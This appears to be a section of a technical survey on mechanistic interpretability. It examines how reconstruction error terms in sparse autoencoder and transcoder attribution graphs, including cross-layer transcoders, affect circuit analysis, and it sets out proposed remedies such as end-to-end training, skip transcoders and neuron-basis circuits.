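*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that the contents of a sentence's error term can change abruptly during an intervention. This happens because TopK SAEs score every feature and keep only the k features with the highest positive scores. The public SAEs that Li tested on Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features. The 17th feature may be almost as strong as the 16th, but it contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

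For example, suppose that A, B and C are orthogonal features, that k is 2, and that zeroing a feature in the previous layer weakens B by 0.2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5A + 2.0B + 1.9C | 5A + 1.8B + 1.9C |
| Selected features | A and B | A and C |
| Reconstruction | 5A + 2.0B | 5A + 1.9C |
| Error term | 1.9C | 1.8B |

The activation has barely changed, but the reconstruction has lost B and gained C. The error term has gained B and lost C, so the two large changes cancel except for the original 0.2. The error contains C before the intervention and B after it. The dictionary has learned both features well, but the reconstruction leaves out whichever one is not in the top two.

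Li found that such reshuffles are typical. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected 74 to 89 per cent of the time. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the change in feature strengths, measured by squared length.

An ordinary attribution graph misses these features because it treats the selection as fixed. In the example, it would predict that B falls from 2.0 to 1.8 and that C remains at zero. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts every feature's new score and then selects the top k again, which gives the correct result in the example. On one of the Pythia-70M pairs, its median error was 0.121, against 0.739 for the ordinary graph, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

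In Li's test on subject-verb agreement, the graph that predicted the features more accurately predicted the output less accurately. Li wrote each graph's predicted strengths back into layer 4 and left the error term as it was before the intervention. The mean error in the predicted change of the logit difference was 0.285 for the margin graph, which had the more accurate features, and 0.146 for the ordinary graph. The margin graph also did worse than predicting no change, which gave an error of 0.237.

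The invented example shows how this can happen. The margin graph correctly predicts strengths of 5 for A and 1.9 for C, but adding the old error of 1.9C gives 5A + 3.8C, which counts C twice and omits B. The ordinary graph predicts 5A + 1.8B, wrongly selecting B instead of C. Adding the old error still gives exactly the right activation, 5A + 1.8B + 1.9C, because the frozen error term supplies the missing C.

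Li's measurements of the error term, which the paper calls the reconstruction residual, support this explanation. On the public TopK pairs, the contribution of the entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the total change in the activation, so the error term must also change to cancel the excess. Li also proves that when one feature replaces another, the length of their combined contribution is at least the cutoff score multiplied by the distance between their directions, minus a term that depends on how far the scores moved. A very small intervention can therefore cause a large change in the reconstruction and an almost equal and opposite change in the error.

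This is a problem for treating the error as a separate mediator. If a circuit keeps an error term fixed while its features change, the error may no longer match the features. If the circuit recomputes the error, much of what appears to flow into the error node may be some named features replacing others. Li also tried to predict effects two layers ahead. Passing on only the predicted feature changes at the middle layer gave prediction errors of 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, while following the whole residual stream gave 0.053. This is a good reason to use the pass-through gradient of Marks and colleagues, which lets influence flow through the error terms.

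The selection rule makes a great difference. SAEs with a ReLU rule keep every feature whose score is positive, so a feature's strength falls smoothly to zero instead of dropping abruptly from the cutoff. In the one pair of ReLU SAEs that Li tested, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5 per cent of the change in strengths, and the ordinary graph's median error was 0.075. The output test covered one task and one pair of TopK SAEs in Pythia-70M, so the size of the problem in larger models is unknown.

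Li also compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. By writing each feature of one SAE as a combination of features from a second, Li could reproduce 85 per cent of an attribution graph, measured by squared size. The figure fell to 47 per cent when Li used only the features the second SAE had selected. Adding back the tenth of the unselected features that were closest to the selection cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 per cent. So the same part of an activation can belong to a named node in one circuit and to the error node in another, even when both describe the same model on the same text.

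## How do transcoder circuits account for their errors?

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. It replaces part of the model's computation, whereas an SAE only describes the vectors the model computes. A transcoder's error is therefore the part of the layer's function that it has not learned.

### From an MLP layer to a transcoder

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore the idea in detail. Their transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer:

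$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the MLP's input, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its strength. The training loss is the same as for an SAE, except that the error is MLP(x) − TC(x).

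For example, suppose a layer computes the absolute value of one number, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the transcoder has learned only the feature ReLU(x).

| Input x | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The error is ReLU(−x), which is half of the computation. On any single input it looks like a plain number.

Transcoders make it easier to trace influence through an MLP. With SAEs on either side of the layer, one feature affects another through thousands of neurons, and the effect depends on the input. Patching one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

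$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature i and $e_j$ the encoder vector of feature j. Only the strength $z_i$ depends on the input. In one test of how much the fixed part reveals, Dunefsky and colleagues worked out what a feature in GPT-2 small meant without reading any of the text that activated it. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and it did.

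On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs at keeping the model's loss low for a given number of active features, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders. In one case study, GPT-2 small favours years later than 37 after "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", and the MLP at layer 10 is important for this. When the researchers kept only a few of that layer's transcoder features, the model did better than with the same number of neurons. But adding the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. The transcoder also never recovered the model's full performance. Its error therefore included both something wrongly added and something missing.

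A node's attribution in these circuits equals the sum of its incoming edges only if the transcoders have no error. An appendix to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* suggests adding error nodes, as Marks and colleagues did, to account for the difference.

### One feature, many layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned the method into a general tool at Anthropic. They replaced the separate transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is

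$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the features that read at layer ℓ′. A feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

CLTs are designed this way because models often strengthen the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path of features that all represented Copenhagen. The CLT replaced this path with features at layer 1.

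Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. A CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 per cent.

Small errors at each layer can add up to large ones. The replacement model substitutes the CLT's prediction for the output of every MLP. Its later layers therefore receive activations altered by earlier errors, which the CLT was not trained on. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with a confidence below 80 per cent. Even so, a graph of the replacement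 model would explain a network that often gives a different answer from the original.

### Matching the output exactly

To account for the errors of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators (the numbers by which it rescales the residual stream before each block), and the CLT's error at every layer and token. The local model uses the recorded attention patterns and denominators as constants and adds each recorded error to the CLT's prediction, so all its activations and outputs on that prompt equal the original's.

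With attention and normalisation fixed, features affect one another linearly. An attribution graph displays these effects. Its nodes are the token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits, and each edge's weight is the amount one node adds to another's input. A feature's incoming edge weights sum to its input, and the feature is active if that sum exceeds its threshold.

The graph for a 36-layer model has 720 error nodes on a 20-token prompt, each representing a whole vector. Other groups have since built the same kind of graph with ordinary transcoders and included the error terms in the same way, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026).

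### Error nodes without inputs

In an attribution graph, an error node has edges to other nodes but no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues write that such nodes "pop out of nowhere". In the SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues, by contrast, earlier features can have edges into an error node. The true transcoder error does depend on the input, because it equals MLP(x) − TC(x), but tracing that dependence would mean differentiating the original MLP, which the transcoder is meant to avoid.

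In the absolute-value layer, the error node can hide the effect of an earlier feature. Suppose that feature has strength u and the layer's input is x = −u. When u is 2, the layer outputs 2, but the transcoder's only feature is inactive. The graph therefore attributes the entire output to the error node and draws no path from the earlier feature, even though that feature determines the output. If an experimenter halves u, the original layer outputs 1, but the local replacement model still outputs 2 because it adds the error recorded when u was 2.

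In the teacher example, the MLP at some middle layer might pass on the subject's number through its transcoder's error. The graph would show an influence on the verb that begins at that layer, but would not connect it to the word "teachers". Frozen errors cause the same problem in faithfulness tests.

Error nodes made the graph for one prompt almost useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but the researchers could not trace these features back to the words that activated them. They point out that such text is very different from the CLT's training data.

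### Measuring how much runs through errors

Two scores summarise how much of a graph consists of errors. Both begin with the edge weights $A_{v,u}$ from node u to node v. The calculation takes absolute values and rescales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}$$

A path's strength is the product of the rescaled edges along it. Adding up the paths of every length gives the influence matrix:

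$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Every path to the output starts at an embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from paths starting at embeddings. These paths pass only through features, because error nodes have no inputs. The graph completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

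Here is a graph with four nodes: an embedding, an error, a feature and a logit.

| Target | From embedding | From error | From feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | +3 | −1 | |
| Logit | 0 | +1 | +4 |

After rescaling, the feature gets 0.75 of its input from the embedding and 0.25 from the error. The logit gets 0.8 from the feature and 0.2 from the error. The embedding's influence on the logit is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the error's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The replacement score is 0.6. For graph completeness, count the two nodes that have inputs and give the logit a weight of 1 and the feature its influence of 0.8:

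$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.78$$

A feature that receives part of its input from an error passes on some of that error's influence. The replacement score counts all of this influence as error, while graph completeness measures how much of the input at each step comes directly from errors. The gap between the scores widens as paths get longer. If features supply 80 per cent of the input at every step, graph completeness stays at 0.8, but the replacement score falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

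### Published scores

On one prompt for the 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for graph completeness. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. Ameisen and colleagues concluded from averages over 260 test prompts that switching to a CLT improved these scores the most. Larger dictionaries also helped, with diminishing returns.

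The two completeness scores are almost the same, so much of the CLT's higher replacement score may come from its shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. A chain that keeps 0.80 of its influence at each of 2.3 steps keeps 0.60 overall, and one that keeps 0.78 at each of 3.7 steps keeps 0.40, both close to the published scores. This is a rough estimate, since the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

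Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, calculated the scores for several CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They used 100 prompts on which the model correctly predicted an uncommon next word. The CLTs all had 32,768 features per layer and differed in the rule for which features activate.

| How the CLT chooses features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Graph completeness |
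|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The top 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| The top 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The CLT with learned thresholds has the largest error, yet it scores higher than the CLT that uses ten features per layer. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around the error nodes. A dictionary can therefore score higher without predicting the MLPs any better. The error also varies widely between layers, which the averages don't show. With ten features per layer, the unexplained variance was about 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers, over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 per cent in the last layer.

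The complete graph may have millions of edges, so researchers usually remove the nodes with little influence on the output before publication. The removed nodes then count as errors in the scores. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, to four sizes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
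| 0.80 (their default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The unexplained part of a small graph consists of the CLT's errors and the features that the researchers could have named but chose to drop.

### Influence is not faithfulness

A graph's replacement score can differ widely from the share of the model's performance that its features would preserve if the errors were removed. The four-node graph has a replacement score of 0.6. Its error lowers the feature's strength from 3 to 2, and the feature adds 4 to the logit, or 2 per unit of strength. The error also adds 1 directly, so the logit is 5. Setting the error to zero raises the feature's strength to 3 and the logit to 6. If the logit is 0 with everything ablated, the faithfulness of the graph without its error is 6/5 = 1.2, twice the replacement score.

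The discrepancy arises because the scores ignore signs. In this graph, the error suppresses the feature and also raises the logit directly. These two effects oppose each other, but the score adds them together.

An error node can also be essential even when its share of influence is low. Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero receives +4 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error node. The error node supplies only a ninth of the total absolute influence, but without it the feature would be inactive. Ablating the error node would reveal this.

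*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports another mismatch, between attribution and the ablation of single features. Most CLT features had no effect when ablated individually, apparently because other features could serve the same function. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. When features were ranked by ablation, the rest of the features in larger circuits had to be chosen at random, and these circuits performed worse than those selected by gradient-based attribution.

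### Interventions in the original model

Because the local replacement model matches the original only on the unchanged prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much the output changed. A feature's total influence on the logit predicted this change better than its direct edge or its strength. The influence of one feature on another also agreed fairly well with the effect of ablating the first on the second (rank correlation 0.72).

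In these tests, the researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers, then hold those outputs and the attention patterns fixed while the rest of the model runs. The direct effect of one feature on the next is then almost certain to match the graph, since both follow from the same weights. The tests therefore mainly check whether the effects further along the path also occur.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its attribution graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is still about the right size but ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. The researchers caution against reading too much into the exact digits, because suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

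In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo ran 45,596 entity-swap interventions on Gemma-2-2B by changing groups of CLT features that they had labelled automatically. In all four factual domains they tested, the groups steered the model as expected from their labels.

Such results support the broad outline of a graph better than its details. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and picked the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did not change the output noticeably.

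In a stricter test, researchers changed the same feature in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The difference grew considerably over further layers. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators cause much of the difference in the size of the changes. The fixed errors probably contribute too, since in the original model they would respond to the intervention.

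Larger dictionaries had smaller reconstruction errors, but the directions of the changes agreed slightly less well and the sizes diverged more. A smaller error evidently doesn't guarantee that the transcoder responds to changes as the model does.

### The right output by another route

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of how a transcoder can have no error on an input and still misrepresent the computation. The layer again computes absolute values, this time of each coordinate of a vector. Transcoders trained on random inputs easily learn the correct features, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each coordinate.

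Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for it:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This feature recognises p and outputs p. The original layer has nothing like it, but it lets the transcoder handle this input with one active feature instead of the three that the correct method needs. Olah found that such features appear when training combines repeated data with pressure for sparsity.

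With λ = 1 and b = 2, the special feature has a strength of 1 on p and gives exactly the right output. The table shows what happens when the first coordinate changes slightly.

| First three inputs | Original layer | Special feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

On p, the error node would be zero and both scores would be perfect. But the graph would attribute each output to all three inputs, even though each output depends on only one.

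Olah proposes using this difference to remedy the problem, by training the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the toy model, this removed the special feature, though the remaining features were still slightly off. It may work less well in a real language model. If a model stores more features than it has neurons, the Jacobian will include side effects of that crowding, which a good transcoder should leave out. Olah presents the whole note as preliminary and held with low confidence.

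A layer-by-layer transcoder can't differ much from the original model's computation, because it has to produce the correct MLP output after every layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to match after each step, which would probably force them to be the same program. A CLT has more freedom, because a feature at layer 1 can write the answer that the original model computes at layer 10.

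### Skipping the middle steps

The training loss even rewards such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature by

$$\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}\rVert\,a_i\big)$$

where $\lVert W_{dec,i}\rVert$ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2. With c and the feature's strength both equal to 1, its penalty is 0.96. Four features that each write to one layer would together cost 3.05. If the CLT instead limits the number of active features, as the TopK versions do, writing to extra layers costs nothing.

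In 2026, researchers tested this argument on a hand-built two-layer network. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs, each +1 or −1, where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. The CLT learned to reconstruct both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Some of its first-layer features detected the four input combinations that make the answer true and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. Separate transcoders trained on the same network used the intermediate XOR results, as the network does.

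One reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the network disagree, such as numbers between −1 and 1, because a wrong explanation matters mainly if it leads to wrong predictions. The researchers replied that two methods can agree on every input and still be different. Their own network bears this out. For inputs from −1 to 1, its answer equals

$$\sum_{s,t = \pm 1} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

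which takes one step and four features, one for each combination of the signs s and t. No input in that range can distinguish the two methods, but an intervention can. If one sets the first layer's result for "a XOR b" to zero on an input where the answer is true, the original network's answer drops to zero, while the one-step formula predicts no change.

It is less clear how often CLTs do this in language models. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found that the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues saw a related pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. When their CLT could distribute its active features freely across layers, it used about 14 at layer 3, compared with an average of 10, although the early layers are easy to reconstruct. They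 too attribute this to features being able to write to later layers with little penalty.

The two kinds of dictionary can also explain the same behaviour differently. When Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, it correctly continues "sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features made the model output "selling" instead. In an invented licence with a similar list, the same intervention shifted the model towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT's graph had no such features and connected the early words almost directly to the output, as if the model had memorised the text.

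Another reader thought the CLT might just have missed a feature here. The researchers answered that the loss makes CLTs likely to miss this kind of feature, but conceded that nobody knows the true circuit and the CLT could be right. Still, the steering result shows that the verb features have an effect.

Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged the risk when they introduced the method. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through the layers, and the CLT's graph did not. They write that if the original model works that way, the CLT is unfaithful to it. Neither score would fall as a result, and skipping a step would raise the replacement score because it shortens the path.

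### Attention patterns

Both kinds of transcoder graph take the attention patterns as given. A graph can show that information about "Sally" moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made some graphs uninformative. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that the model had copied the letter B from the list of options.

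Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of where each attention head looks. Before the final step that turns scores into a pattern, a head's score for a pair of tokens is

$$x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the token that is looking and $x_k$ is the residual stream at the token it may look at. Replacing both vectors with SAE features, a constant and an error term turns the score into a sum over pairs. Some pairs consist of two features, which people can interpret, and others involve an error on one side or both. Because the two sides multiply, the errors weigh more heavily here. If features supply 90 per cent of what the head reads on each side, pairs of features account for only 81 per cent of the score.

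In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to "1945" because of features there that mark a correct answer. When the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly.

To make the method work, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. They had also tried replacing the attention layers with a kind of transcoder, and adding SAEs for the attention outputs. In both cases, errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. Residual-stream SAEs avoid this, but influence through an MLP is then no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

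The edges also use the model's attention pattern from the original prompt. If a feature influences the output by redirecting a head's attention, that influence appears in the breakdown of the head's score, not as an edge in the graph. The breakdown is incomplete because tokens compete for attention, and a high score for one token doesn't explain why the others scored lower. Researchers can inspect the other scores by hand, but the method doesn't yet identify which ones matter.

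Kamath and colleagues also tried to find out how the model identified 1945 as correct. The features that mark the correct answer seemed to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war. They could not follow the mechanism further because error nodes obscured the inputs from the other tokens.

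## Can a circuit be built with smaller error terms, or with none?

Error nodes obscure mechanisms even in the most developed transcoder graphs. To shrink them, some researchers allow more features, train the dictionary differently or add a linear path. Others build circuits from the model's own neurons, which leave no reconstruction error, or train a new model whose neurons are easier to follow.

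### More features

The simplest way to reduce the error is to let more features be active at once. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs on the MLP layers of Pythia-160M. Inserting an SAE raised the model's loss by 1.10 per cent with 32 active features per token and by 0.79 per cent with 64. But the features were harder to describe with 64 active, and the average score for their descriptions fell from 70.2 to 67.2 per cent. To score a description, a language model reads it and judges which of 100 texts activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

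A dictionary with too many active features may also learn the wrong ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4 per cent when it kept 50.

One can instead enlarge the dictionary and keep the number of active features the same, which mainly reduces the linear part of the error. But further enlargement can stop helping. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) increased the dictionary size from 46,080 to 76,800 features in GPT-2 small and saw no noticeable improvement in the trade-off between sparsity and loss.

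### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues suspected that the training objective was the problem. An SAE trained on reconstruction learns features that explain much of the variance, whether or not the model uses them. They suggest this may be why Marks and colleagues found so much of the effect in error nodes.

Their end-to-end SAE learns from the model's output instead. During training, the program replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the unchanged model and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The loss penalises the KL divergence between the two and the use of many features, but not poor reconstruction.

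The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and the later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, the end-to-end SAEs increased the loss by less than 45 per cent as much as the ordinary SAE did. Their automated interpretability scores were no worse, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

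The SAE trained only to match the output reconstructed the activations of later layers much worse than the ordinary SAE did. Its training doesn't penalize errors that leave the output unchanged, but the SAE may also reach the right output by a route that the model doesn't use. An invented example shows how a circuit could hide such a route. Suppose that an activation is (0, 0) for a singular noun and (2, 0) for a plural one, and that m is the sum of the two coordinates. The model uses only the first coordinate. The dictionary has one feature, (0, 1), whose strength equals the activation's first coordinate.

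| | Singular | Plural | Effect on m of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Reconstruction | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Error term | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | 0 |

The reconstruction gives the right output, so the end-to-end loss is perfect. The error node has no effect on m and drops out of the circuit. But the circuit now attributes the output to a direction the model never uses, and the direction the model does use is in the error term.

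Braun and colleagues foresaw this risk, and their third SAE also has to reproduce the activations of later layers. If the next layer in the example passed on the two coordinates separately, the extra loss would penalise reconstructing (2, 0) as (0, 2). In GPT-2 small, this SAE matched the later layers almost as well as the ordinary one and kept most of the gain in sparsity. It also learned similar features when retrained from different random starting values, unlike the SAE trained on the output alone.

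Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reduced the compute the method needs. He trained SAEs on reconstruction as usual and added the output loss only for the last 25 million tokens, a few per cent of a typical training run. This removed 20 to 50 per cent of the extra loss the SAEs caused. On Gemma-2-2B, this approach usually did as well as using the output loss throughout, in about half the time.

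Several smaller changes gave much of the same benefit as the short fine-tuning, and combining them with it added little. For example, a very small adjustment to the SAE's weights (a rank-2 adapter) achieved more than half of the improvement. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share a source of error that is easy to correct. If so, part of an error node may be a simple distortion rather than many missing features.

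Karvonen expects circuits built with fine-tuned SAEs to have less influential error nodes, but fine-tuning did not consistently improve the features themselves. For ReLU SAEs, fine-tuning made it easier to find single features that matched known concepts, but harder to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier by ablating features, as SHIFT does.

In a full circuit, errors also build up from layer to layer, as they did in the replacement model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore compares transcoders' results on clean activations with their results on activations that contain errors from earlier layers. If each transcoder reproduced its MLP exactly, the two sets of results would be similar.

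A model with L layers allows $2^L$ combinations of original and replaced layers, too many to train on. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which uses transcoders to study how two models differ, uses a training loss that covers combinations that switch once between replaced and original layers. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes training transcoders from the last layer backwards. The last transcoder learns to predict the output, and each earlier one the features that the next layer will use.

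### Adding a linear path

Paulo and colleagues reduced the error of transcoders by changing their design. Their skip transcoder adds a matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

The skip path handles whatever the layer does that is roughly linear, so the features only have to represent the rest.

Adding a skip path removes the transcoder's error in the absolute-value layer from the previous section. With only the feature ReLU(x), the transcoder had an error on every negative input. With a skip path, that one feature is enough, because |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x. For x = −2, the feature is inactive and the skip path alone gives the correct output of 2. The skip path also connects that output to the earlier feature that determined x, which an error node in an attribution graph can't do.

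Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, using 32 active features per token.

| Model | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: skip transcoder | Description score: SAE | Description score: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.10% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.49% | 0.43% | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50% | 1.00% | 71.7% | 79.4% |
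| Gemma-2-2B | 1.60% | 0.53% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

On Pythia-160M, an ordinary transcoder scored 78.7 per cent for its descriptions but raised the loss by 1.23 per cent, more than the SAE did. The better descriptions therefore come mainly from using a transcoder, and the smaller increase in loss comes from the skip path.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) supports the use of transcoders with a test on a model whose true features are known. The MLP's output is always a sparse sum of fixed directions, so an SAE could in principle reconstruct it perfectly. But the directions the SAEs learned had an average best-match cosine similarity of only 0.37 to 0.47 with the true ones. Transcoders did better on every measure in every configuration.

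The skip path makes circuits harder to interpret because it is a full matrix, through which any input direction can affect any output direction. An edge through it shows that one feature influences another, but no feature inside the layer explains how. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting the matrix to future work. They expect skip transcoders to produce better circuits because their errors are smaller, but did not build any circuits.

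### Neurons without a remainder

According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so a circuit might be able to use the neurons themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that the answer depends on which numbers are counted as neurons.

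An MLP first computes a long list of hidden values, $h_j$, by applying a nonlinear function. It then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output:

$$y = \sum_j h_j\,w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the vector that hidden neuron j adds to the output. The equation has the same form as an SAE's, with $h_j$ as the strength and $w_j$ as the direction, but it has no error term because the model itself computes the output this way.

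Earlier circuit studies used the coordinates of the output y as their neurons. These are a poor choice because one hidden neuron usually changes many of them. If a hidden neuron for "plural" adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to y, a circuit needs four nodes to represent it with output coordinates but only one with hidden neurons. Hidden neurons are also more likely to be meaningful individually, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately but not on each coordinate of y. This encourages the model to align its concepts with hidden neurons.

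Arora and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four sentence structures, they ranked nodes on 300 sentence pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. The nodes could be hidden MLP neurons; coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs or residual stream; or SAE features for those same three. They used the same metric and mean ablation as Marks and colleagues.

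With integrated gradients as the ranking method, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates at comparable faithfulness and completeness, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With a better ranking method, they were no longer larger than circuits built from SAEs for MLP outputs, and about 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

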